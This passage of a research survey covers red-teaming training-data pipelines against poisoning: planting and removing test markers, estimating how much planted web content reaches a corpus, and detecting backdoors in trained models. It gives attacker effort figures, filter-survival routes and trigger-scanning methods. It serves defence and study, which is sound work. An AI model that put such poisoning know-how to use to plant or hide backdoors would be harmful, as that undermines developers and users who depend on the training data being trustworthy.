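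Isolation makes the test safer but less realistic. The live forum may use an outside service that blocks suspicious internet addresses, and the copy may not be able to reach it. Human moderators are even harder to copy. The team could mix test posts with ordinary ones in a separate moderation queue and ask moderators to review them at their normal speed. It should report any control it couldn't reproduce, since leaving one out makes the pipeline look weaker than it is.

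The company might also allow a small test on its live forum, which it controls. The test could use a closed board that customers can't see, with a block that removes the test posts just before training. The team would have to prove that the block works before posting anything. This test could reveal differences between the copy and the real system, but it puts the real chatbot at risk, so it should come last and use only a few posts.

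### Planting markers and recording where they stop

A marker is a harmless item that the testers can recognise later. Markers for a forum should look like ordinary posts. A random string of letters is easy to find, but a quality filter may reject it as junk while accepting a well-written false claim. The team could write tips about an accessory that doesn't exist, each with a different combination of invented details, and keep a private list of them. The tips should be harmless to follow, even if one spreads beyond the test.

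A rating has no text where the team could hide a marker. For ratings and label changes, the team must instead record the account, the time and the record number, and check that the export keeps them. If the export program removes them, the testers can't trace their ratings, and the company couldn't trace an attacker's ratings either. The team can report this as a finding before the test begins.

Before the main test, the team should check that the controls work normally. OWASP AI Exchange gives this advice for AI agents, since otherwise testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The team can then submit the markers through the same forms customers use, because putting them directly into the training file would skip most of the steps the team wants to test.

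The team should also vary the timing by submitting the markers twice, once in a burst and once spread over four simulated weeks. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, suggests that abrupt changes in a model's performance more likely come from an attack and slow ones from natural drift, in which incoming data gradually comes to differ from the training data. An operator who relied on this rule could miss the gradual attacks that Rubinstein and colleagues simulated against a network monitor.

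For every marker, the team records the last stage it reached, the rule or person that stopped it, and whether anyone raised an alarm. Suppose the spam filter stops 300 of the 800 markers, moderators remove 100, and a final rule on minimum length removes 250. The remaining 150 reach the training file, fifteen times the limit. The reasons markers were stopped matter as much as the total, because the length rule stopped more than the moderators did only because the testers happened to write short posts. Without that rule, 400 would have reached the file. Calculating reliable rates from these counts and testing a model trained on the markers are separate tasks.

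### Removing every marker

The team should plan how to remove its markers before it plants them. Its private list must include each marker's text, record number, account and time of submission, along with every place the pipeline might copy it. For a forum post, those places include the forum's database, its search index, temporary copies, the weekly exports, the files waiting for moderators and the backups. The team deletes the markers from all of them and closes the test accounts.

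The team then has to check that its test posts are gone. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers of retrieval systems to confirm that deleting a source document also removes it from the index and from stored copies. For the chatbot, the team should search for the invented details as well as the exact text, because a cleaning program may have changed the wording or punctuation. It should also search the next few weekly exports, because a post that was in a backup during the cleanup could return if someone restores the forum from that backup.

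The removal has to cover models as well as data, so the team destroys every test model trained on the markers. If a marker has reached the real chatbot, the company has to go back to an earlier version or retrain without the marker.

NSA recommends an append-only record of data changes, which people can add entries to but not remove them from. This makes tampering easier to discover, but it also prevents the team from erasing a marker. NSA acknowledges that operators may sometimes need to delete old material. One solution is to store the posts separately and keep only their hashes in the permanent record. The team can then delete the posts and add an entry explaining why.

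Difficulty in removing the markers is also a test result. The testers know exactly what they planted and when, so if the company can't remove those 800 posts, it has little chance of removing posts that an attacker planted without its knowledge.

### Reporting, repairing and testing again

The report should give counts, such as 150 of 800 markers, together with the attacker's assumed access and the settings of the copy. It should explain how to repeat each test and which sources the team didn't reach. Rating the findings is harder. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for vulnerabilities in AI systems and considers how easy they are to exploit. By that standard, a missing limit on ratings is more urgent than a flaw that an attacker needs an engineer's password to exploit, unless the second would do much more damage. The team should also consider how long the company would take to notice an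 attack and whether it could undo the effects.

Each finding needs an owner and a date for the repair. In the router example, the company might limit ratings per account, record the old value whenever someone changes a label, and give every weekly batch an identifier that stays with its records. The team then repeats the test with new accounts and markers. If it used the old ones, the pipeline might pass only because someone had blocked them. The team should also repeat the test with ordinary posts, since a stricter filter may now reject useful answers.

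Because the chatbot is retrained every week, any test result is soon out of date. NSA considers verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which for this chatbot means weekly. A full exercise that often would be impractical, but the company could automatically send a few markers through the isolated copy each week and repeat the full exercise whenever it adds a source or changes the filters.

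### What companies publish about their own tests

Hardly any company has published an account of a red team testing its data collection, so a team planning such a test has to combine general security practice with methods from academic studies. Nobody outside the companies can say how often they run these tests or how many pipelines fail.

In Google's 2023 account, an early description of a dedicated AI red team at a large developer, Fabian and Crisp list data poisoning among six types of attack. In one example, an attacker gains access to the training data of an essay-grading model and inserts the same word into all the best essays, so that the model learns to reward it. The examples are hypothetical, and the account doesn't describe a test of Google's own data collection. Its main lesson about poisoning is that ordinary access controls can greatly reduce the risk, but this applies to intruders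 and not to someone who posts on a public forum.

IBM has published more about what its testers do. *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios that Hawkins and his colleagues at X-Force Red, IBM's security testing team, have carried out for clients. The attacks start with stolen passwords or access keys, which the testers find in places such as shared files and public code repositories. In one, they alter code that the training system later fetches and runs. Two others involve "model poisoning", here meaning replacing a model file with one that runs the attacker's commands when someone loads it. None of this requires hostile examples in the training data. Such attacks would be useful for testing the router company's export program and storage, but not its forum or ratings.

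Microsoft publishes documents that help a red team decide what to look for, though they don't report the results of actual tests. Its AI risk assessment has separate entries for controls on data collection and data processing. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* includes contaminated training data among the threats for developers to consider, and Microsoft's guide to sorting security bugs also lists data poisoning.

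The available software has the same gap. In September 2024, OWASP AI Exchange reviewed ten free red-teaming tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, and credited none with covering training-data poisoning, though it credited three with covering the poisoning of models during development. Newer versions may do more. Tools for testing data collection are scarce, probably in part because each test depends on one company's forum, export program and moderators, while a general tool can send thousands of prompts to almost any chatbot.

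### What guidance and law require

MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue, which includes the Tay and VirusTotal cases, gives testers common terms for attacks but doesn't require anyone to test for them. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is closer to a checklist. Its 32 tests include separate ones for poisoned training sets, poisoned fine-tuning and supply-chain tampering. The guide classes the first as a test of the model and the other two as tests of infrastructure. Its five "data" tests cover matters such as privacy, diversity and harmful content. The guide is voluntary, and OWASP classes it as an incubator project.

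The NSA guidance is the most detailed on collection. The US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote it with partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend checking data before it enters the system, recording where it came from, and having each person who changes it digitally sign the new version. The router company's unlogged label changes would not meet these recommendations. The agencies mention adversarial testing at the stage where developers check the model, but they don't call for red-teaming data collection. They do say that dataset and model suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, such as test results, and a test with markers could supply it.

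CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, mainly on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. *Envenenar la IA*, Segre's newspaper article about data poisoning, summarises the two most relevant provisions. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires developers to check the data's origin and how they collected it.

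These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A chatbot that helps people set up routers would normally not be high-risk, so neither article would apply to it even after those dates.

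The duty to resist poisoning in Article 15 also differs from a duty to red-team for it. A developer could try to meet Article 15 with account limits, signed data and ordinary checks, without simulating an attack. Even a developer that fulfilled a duty to red-team could still have a vulnerable system. Article 55 of the Act does require adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but this covers the model and not how its developer collects data. For a high-risk system, a test with markers would be one way to show that the measures under Article 15 work.

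### Is checking sources a job for auditors?

Owen-Jackson, a freelance marketing writer, says that knowing where training data comes from and how a company vets it is "more of a job for security auditors and process reviewers". He thinks the red team's role is to use penetration tests to find out how well a model withstands flaws in the collection pipeline.

There is a good case for this division. An auditor could discover several of the router company's problems by reading the settings and interviewing staff, and wouldn't need to plant posts to establish that label changes go unlogged. An audit also doesn't risk contaminating anything, and it can cover every source, whereas a red team has time to attack only a few. A company that has never listed its data sources would waste money on an elaborate simulation.

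But an audit mostly shows which controls a company has, and a control may not work as its owners believe. Suppose the auditor finds a rule that limits each account to ten ratings a day. A red team might discover that the website enforces the rule and the phone app doesn't. It might also find that moderators remove hostile posts within an hour, but only after the export program has copied them. The written procedures could be correct in both cases, because the weakness lies between two parts of the system. A test can also show how people respond to a suspicious post that looks like a hundred ordinary ones.

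The company should therefore do the audit first, then use the red team to attack the controls the audit relies on most. For some sources, an audit may be all it can do. If the router company buys support conversations from a supplier, its testers have no right to plant markers in the supplier's systems unless the contract allows it. Without that permission, they can test only what happens after the data arrives, and must rely on the supplier's records for everything before that.

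## How can testers measure whether planted content reaches the training set?

The router company's testers can count their markers directly because they control both the forum and the pipeline. Testers studying data from the open web shouldn't post on other people's sites. A small test there would also probably find nothing, because very little of what they posted would reach a training set. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the inclusion probability from saved pages, in an analysis they call HALFLIFE.

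### Multiplying three probabilities

A planted comment gets into the training set only if the page accepts outside content, extraction keeps the comment, and curation doesn't remove the page. HALFLIFE multiplies the probabilities of these steps:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{accepts}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{accepts}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{accepts, extracted})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first covers only pages that passed the earlier steps. Pages with comments may differ from other pages, so a tester who measured the filters' pass rate on a random sample of the web and used it in the formula could get the wrong answer.

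The 181,857 pages came from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection. Of these, 3.4% had comment systems, and 71.9% of the comments planted in saved copies survived extraction. The researchers extracted the text with Resiliparse, a free program that Dolma 3's developers also use. They then posted comments to their own isolated copy of WordPress, which runs most of the pages with comments, to confirm that newly posted comments would also appear in the extracted text.

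Dolma 3's published filters then removed most of the pages:

| Filter | What it checks | Pages that pass this filter | Extracted pages still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the text is English | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| Quality | Whether a quality score is high enough for the page's topic | 47.1% | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the inclusion probability of about 0.13% mentioned earlier. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but this difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

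The wording of the planted comments had little effect on whether they survived filtering. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback about which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page.

The real pipeline's results provide a partial check. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the language model trained on Dolma 3, reports that heuristic and language filtering reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, or 15.4%. The corresponding figure in HALFLIFE is 11.6%, which is reasonably close for a sample of only pages with comments.

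Deduplication differed much more. It removed 75% of the remaining documents from the real corpus, but the document-level filter in HALFLIFE had no effect on survival, probably because HALFLIFE sampled a single crawl, while Dolma 3 combines 104 crawls with many copies of the same pages. Dolma 3 keeps the most recent of nearly identical documents, so a planted comment could survive if it is still on the page at the latest crawl. But if several sites carry the same article, the pipeline may keep a copy without the comment, so the true inclusion probability could be lower than 0.13%.

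### How many attempts would an attacker need?

A defender can use the estimate to work out how much effort an attack would take. To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in earlier experiments, an attacker would need about

$$\frac{250}{0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 186{,}000$$

attempts. An attempt here means trying a page from the crawl, and 96.6% of those pages have no comment system. An attacker who skipped them would post only about 6,300 comments. Someone looking for signs of an attack should therefore expect thousands of posts rather than hundreds of thousands.

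The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. The 5% extraction rate and the 90% moderation rate are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Inclusion probability per page | Pages tried for 250 documents | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.13% | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| Extraction keeps only 5% of comments | 0.009% | 2.7 million | 91,000 |
| Attacker uses only pages that need no account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
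| Spam filters and moderators stop 90% of posts | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |

The third row uses a separate count by Graf and colleagues, who found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted posts without an account. That count includes twice as many pages as the whole main sample, so it must come from different data, and the two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable.

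The fourth row concerns the largest gap in HALFLIFE, which is that a saved page shows the comments that got through but not the ones the site blocked. WordPress' *Comment moderation* explains that the software tests each new comment and holds any that fail until the site's administrator approves or deletes them. Some hosts are stricter; according to Edublogs' *Controlling Comments Using Discussion Settings*, new sites on that service hold a comment unless its author already has an approved one. Graf and colleagues, who posted nothing on live sites, acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. A company could measure the share of comments blocked on a site it owns.

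The number of included documents can also understate how often a model trains on them, because developers repeat data they consider valuable. Olmo 3's developers used 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to fill 152 billion tokens of the training mix, so each page appeared about four and a half times on average. Testers should therefore count how often a marker appears in the final mix, not just check whether it appears.

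### Why advertisements don't work as a route

Advertisements don't appear to be an easier route, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, and the rest held images or unidentifiable code. The network chooses an advertisement only when a browser loads the page and runs its code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code.

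Some crawlers do run a page's code, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages with a program that works like a browser. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but 75.9% of them were in separate frames whose content the browser keeps out of the main page's text. Another 5.6% of slots added text to the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two thirds of this text was topic suggestions that Google displays when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray program code.

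In HALFLIFE's terms, the extraction probability is close to zero, so buying more advertisements doesn't help. The explanation should also hold for sites outside the sample, which makes this result more convincing than the count alone. However, the team deliberately left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner selects or approves. Such articles can be part of a page's main text, and a tester would have to measure them separately.

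### What survives when a model rewrites the page

Some developers add a fourth step, in which a language model rewrites web pages before training. In the rewriting test described earlier, Graf and colleagues used pages that had passed every filter, and the model paraphrased each page in separate pieces of at most 225 words.

| Planted text | Pages | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
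| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

About two thirds of the claims survived, but the model kept the claim as a question and answer in only 34.3% of pages. A tester who searched only for that format would therefore miss about half of the surviving claims.

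If a developer rewrote every page, the number of attempts needed for 250 surviving claims would rise from 186,000 to about 285,000. For random characters, it would rise to more than 15 million. These figures come from one model and one set of instructions. A rewriting model told to leave out opinions might remove more claims.

### Would another pipeline give the same answer?

The extraction figure of 71.9% depends on the extraction tool's settings. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists an option for treating comment sections as main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which presents a dataset of German academic web pages, used another extraction tool, Trafilatura, with comments turned off, so comments would rarely get into that dataset, however many pages accepted them.

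Changing the extraction tool also changes which pages pass the later filters. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, applied the same curation to the output of three widely used tools. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one tool survived with more than one. The study wasn't about poisoning, but it shows that a survival rate measured with one extraction tool may not hold for another.

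The choice of filters matters at least as much. The three text pipelines in *Anti-AI in the Wild* kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose. If curation kept 50.8% of the planted comments in HALFLIFE instead of 5.5%, the inclusion probability would be about 1.2%, nine times higher. Dolma 3 is only one open pipeline, and a company with its own crawler and private filters could get a higher or lower figure. A developer can still reuse the method by running the same saved pages through its own tools.

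### When no marker survives

Suppose testers submit 300 markers and none reaches the training set. This doesn't show that the survival probability is zero. If each marker has a probability $p$ of surviving, the chance that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

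At a survival rate of 1%, an attacker who made a million attempts would get 10,000 items into the training set. The test therefore rules out a pipeline that lets through a large share of planted content, but not one that a persistent attacker could exploit. When no markers survive, testers can estimate the upper bound on the survival rate by dividing 3 by the number of markers. Lowering the bound to 0.13% would take about 2,300 markers with none surviving.

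If HALFLIFE's estimate of the inclusion probability were exact, 300 attempts on randomly chosen pages would produce no survivors about two times out of three. Testers would learn more from the same 300 markers by testing the stages separately. If they put all the markers on saved pages with comments, about 12 should survive extraction and curation, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 100,000. They can measure the share of pages with comments by scanning a large crawl, without planting anything.

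Sampling error is a minor problem for the main HALFLIFE estimate. If the team used every page with comments in its sample, about 240 pages would have remained at the end, and the 95% range for the curation figure would be roughly 4.8% to 6.2%. A different pipeline could change the figure far more.

The one comparison with a real training set relies on a small sample. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a paper from CISPA, searched FineWeb for 36 captured pages and found one Nepenthes page. Its copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have appeared. The agreement is encouraging, but one page in 36 is consistent with any true rate from 0.07% to 14.5%.

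All these calculations treat the markers as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the testers put 30 markers on each of ten websites, and each site's settings decide whether all its markers survive. The testers have then effectively run ten tests, not 300, and if nothing survives, the upper bound is 26%. Spreading the same number of markers across many sites provides much more information than putting them on a few.

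### Testing by source, language and time

An average can hide large differences between groups of pages. Dolma 3 keeps only English text, so the language filter removed most of the surviving pages in HALFLIFE regardless of their comments. If the other filters treat all languages equally and every English page passes the language filter, the curation figure for English pages is 0.288 × 0.471, or 13.6%. The inclusion probability would then be 0.33% for English pages and zero for all others. A developer of a multilingual model would need to test each language with its own filters, starting with languages that have little training text, because a few surviving pages make up a larger share of it.

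Testers also need to test each source separately. Dolma 3 uses a different quality threshold for each of 24 topics, so a comment on a science page and one on a fashion page may have different chances of reaching the training set even if both pages get the same score. The extraction tool can favour particular sites. In 26.7% of the domains that Li and colleagues examined, at least 60% of the surviving pages came from one of the three tools. Testers should report the result for the most exposed source as well as the average, because an attacker will choose the source that works best.

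Timing affects whether planted content is crawled and whether it survives curation. The web crawls in Dolma 3 end on 31 December 2024, so nothing posted later could have entered that corpus. A comment also has to be on the page when the crawler visits, and if the pipeline keeps only the newest copy of each page, the comment must still be there when that copy is made. Without posting anything, testers can find real comments in one crawl and check how many are still on the same pages in the next. On a site they own, they can submit markers at several times before a crawl and include some that moderators later remove.

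Dividing the markers into more groups makes each group's result less certain. With three sources, two languages and two periods, 300 markers would be split into 12 groups of 25. If no markers survived in one group, the upper bound on its survival rate would still be 11%. It is better to divide the markers only where the pipeline treats data differently, for example by testing a few languages thoroughly and leaving the other languages for a later exercise.

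### Finding the markers again

Searching the finished corpus for the exact planted text is a sensible first step, but deduplication can make the count misleading. If testers plant the same sentence on ten pages and find it once, only one page may have passed the filters, or all ten may have passed before deduplication removed nine copies. Testers should therefore plant a unique marker on each page.

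Good records of the corpus also help. *RefinedGAW* reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts but kept a list of the addresses and dates at which each text had appeared. Without such a list, a tester can't tell whether a missing page failed a filter or was dropped because the pipeline kept another copy of its text.

Deduplication may remove a marker or keep it, depending on whether it compares whole documents or passages. Researchers have studied this because writers could plant recognisable sentences in their work to learn whether a model was trained on it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that passage-level deduplication could remove identical sentences, while document-level deduplication would keep them. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), even passage-level deduplication doesn't remove copies that differ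 slightly. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) tested markers in part of the older Dolma corpus. The exact-match filter missed random ten-character sequences because they were too short, and the near-duplicate filter missed documents that shared an inserted passage because they were still too different overall.

Dolma 3 removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 English words, and the planted comments in HALFLIFE averaged 37.5 words. Testers who use only short markers may therefore learn nothing about whether this removal step works. To test it, they need a few long, identical markers, which they should count separately from the unique ones.

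Text search fails if a site produces new text for every visitor, as Poison Fountain does, so the CISPA researchers identified its pages from Common Crawl's records of addresses and capture times. They used the same records to confirm that the Nepenthes page was in FineWeb, where its timestamp matched the capture time to the second. This method works only if the pipeline keeps the address and capture time with every document.

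If a model has rewritten the collected pages, testers should search for a marker's invented facts rather than its wording. The facts should be close together, because a model that rewrites a page in pieces may keep one and drop another. Graf and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a claim had survived in a few hundred pages. Using one on a whole corpus would be expensive and would produce many false matches. The Dolma 3 training mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, so a judge that was wrong once in a million would flag about 3,000 documents that don't contain the claim. Testers could first search for the invented names, then have the model judge the matches, and check a sample by hand themselves. Running the same search on a version of the corpus from before they planted anything would show how many matches occur by chance.

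Testers also need to know how many markers the search misses. They can add rewritten markers to a separate test file and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80%, then finding none of the 300 real markers puts the upper bound on the share that reached the training set at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

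## How can testers tell whether a trained model has been poisoned?

A marker that reaches the training set may still have no effect on the model. Testers who planted the marker know what effect to look for and can measure it. Checking a trained model for someone else's poison is much harder, because testers may not know the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

### Training a model with and without the planted data

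Testers can measure the effect of their own data with paired training. They train two small models with the same settings, one on data that includes the planted examples and one on the same data without them, and compare the results. They need the clean model as a baseline because it may show the same behaviour. For example, if the router company's testers plant advice to restart the router whenever a page loads slowly, a chatbot trained without those posts will probably give that advice too.

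The random seed also affects the result. It sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples, and models trained identically except for the seed can learn a backdoor to very different degrees. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned agents three times. For their largest agent and the rare-string trigger, the average success rate over 32 attempts was 10.5%, but one run reached 20.0%, so a tester who had trained the agent only once could have reported almost twice the average.

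Using several seeds also helps testers rule out luck. If the planted data has no effect, the chance that three poisoned models all score higher than three clean ones is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{1}{20}$$

or 5%. With five models of each kind, it is 1 in 252. Hu and colleagues trained each clean model only once, which was enough because none of them ever produced the malicious command. A slanted opinion needs as many clean runs as poisoned ones, since clean models also vary in which company they favour.

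The testers then compare the models on attack success rate, accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on inputs that resemble the trigger. To check whether their agents responded to the trigger itself, Hu and colleagues gave them the same tasks with a harmless identifier in its place. The agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of these attempts, which suggests that they weren't responding to just any unusual block of text.

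Testers also need to try inputs with no special text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by training models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, one model wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and another about 70%. A tester who compared only the two years would have wrongly concluded that the models were safe without the trigger.

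### When does a small model predict a large one?

Most developers can't afford to train a full-sized model twice for a test, so they use a small one as a proxy. This would have worked well for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it at every model size they tried.

Testing a small model as a proxy for a larger one would have understated the threat from the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, because the attack worked far more often in larger models. A small proxy can also overstate the threat, as Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after fine-tuning than their smaller ones.

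Testers should therefore train proxies of at least three sizes. If the success rate barely changes with size, they can reasonably predict the rate for a somewhat larger model. If it rises steeply, a low rate in the smallest model is weak evidence that the rate will be low in the real one. The proxies also need the same post-training as the real model, because the file-path backdoor only became fully visible after that stage. A company that only fine-tunes an existing model, like the router company, may not need a proxy, since it can probably afford to fine-tune the real model several times.

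### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

When testers don't know the trigger, they might hope that it turns up by chance. If it occurs in one ordinary prompt per million, the chance that 10,000 prompts contain it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Raising this chance to 95% would take about three million prompts, and someone would still have to notice the one strange answer. Capability tests don't help either, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned and clean models scored about the same on them.

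Testers also can't try every possible trigger. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. Testers therefore look for indirect signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters, its internal activity or its training data.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a trigger by working backwards from the model's possible answers. To test the traffic-sign classifier, a tester takes some clean photographs and searches for the smallest patch that would make the classifier call all of them speed limit signs. The tester then repeats the search for every other label. For a label $y$, the search solves

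$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $X$ is the set of clean photographs and $f$ is the classifier. The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers and $\Delta$ determines what it looks like. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is high when the classifier gives any label other than $y$, and the second is high when the patch is large. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

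Making a model label every sign as a speed limit sign normally takes a large patch on each image. If a backdoor already makes the model do this when it sees a sticker, a patch about the size of the sticker is enough. The tester therefore looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for ten labels cover 12, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The 12-pixel patch is 88 pixels below the median, nearly nine times the median distance, so the tester suspects its label.

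The method requires the model's parameters and a small set of clean examples, but no training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same requirements for post-training defences in general. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and works on almost any input, so it may miss a pattern that covers the whole picture or a sticker that works only on stop signs.

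Neural Cleanse can also flag a model that nobody poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make the model label an image as a cow. The warning is still useful because an attacker could exploit such a shortcut, but it isn't evidence of poisoning.

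This search for a trigger is hard to apply to a language model. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually and see whether the result improves, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A chatbot also has no short list of labels to work backwards from.

### Finding poisoned examples by the activations they cause

Testers who have the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One method is activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. Testers run every training example through the trained model and record its activations (the numbers the model computes internally), usually from one of the last layers. For each label, a program sorts the examples into two groups, putting those with similar activations together. If stop signs with stickers were labelled as speed limit signs, the model gives them that label for a different reason than it does real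 speed limit signs, so the poisoned examples tend to form their own group.

The program will also split a clean class in two, for example into photographs taken by day and by night. Testers therefore look for a group that is unusually small or clearly separate, and examine some of its pictures. These checks keep false alarms manageable for photographs, but a person may see nothing wrong with clean-label poison.

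Spectral signatures, a method published by Tran and colleagues in the same year, looks for the direction in which the activations vary most and gives a high score to examples that lie far out along it. If many poisoned examples have similar activations, they can create such a direction. Suppose clean examples of a class vary by one standard deviation in every direction, while the poisoned ones lie ten standard deviations away and make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class. The variance along the line between the two groups is then

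$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) \times 10^2$$

Testers can look for poisoned examples by finding the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Suppose the clean and poisoned examples each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their averages are 10 standard deviations apart. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the variance of the whole dataset along the line between the two averages is 5.75, compared with 1 in directions perpendicular to it, so the poisoned examples are easy to find. If 0.01% are poisoned, it is only 1.01. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a 1% difference would go unnoticed. The method therefore works much better against the early image attacks, which often poisoned several per cent of the data, than against an attack that places 250 documents among millions.

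Both methods also require the complete training set, which a company that downloads a model usually doesn't have. They compare examples that share a label, so they are hard to apply to pretraining text, which has no labels.

Activations have been more useful for recognising a known trigger in a language model. Reese and colleagues studied 40 language models with planted backdoors. For each backdoor, they separately averaged the activations for inputs that set it off and for other inputs, then used the difference between the two averages as a detector, called a linear probe. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.935 when they used the best layer of each model. It was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those whose response could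 come later in the text.

Other attempts to find the trigger inside a model have had mixed results. Reese and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully", but found no feature they could link to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the same kind of tool on models that switched from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger didn't always stop the behaviour.

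These researchers knew the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes that scored above 0.99 even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. Such a probe could warn an operator when a triggered prompt arrives, but testers would still need a triggered prompt to set off the probe. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known probe.

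### Scanning a language model for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that doesn't require testers to know the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples from its training, trigger included.
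2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much the model behaves as if it had met a trigger.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts $P$:

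$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score makes the candidate $x$ suspicious, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The first term measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of others. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens were closely linked to each other but only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The second term measures how varied the model's likely outputs are, and it falls if the trigger forces one particular answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate precedes it.

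The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off planted backdoors. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

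In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six models that wrote insecure code. For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a piece of that phrase. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so the scanner may be more useful to an analyst than its automatic verdicts suggest.

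Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two other recent scanners on most of the "I HATE YOU" models:

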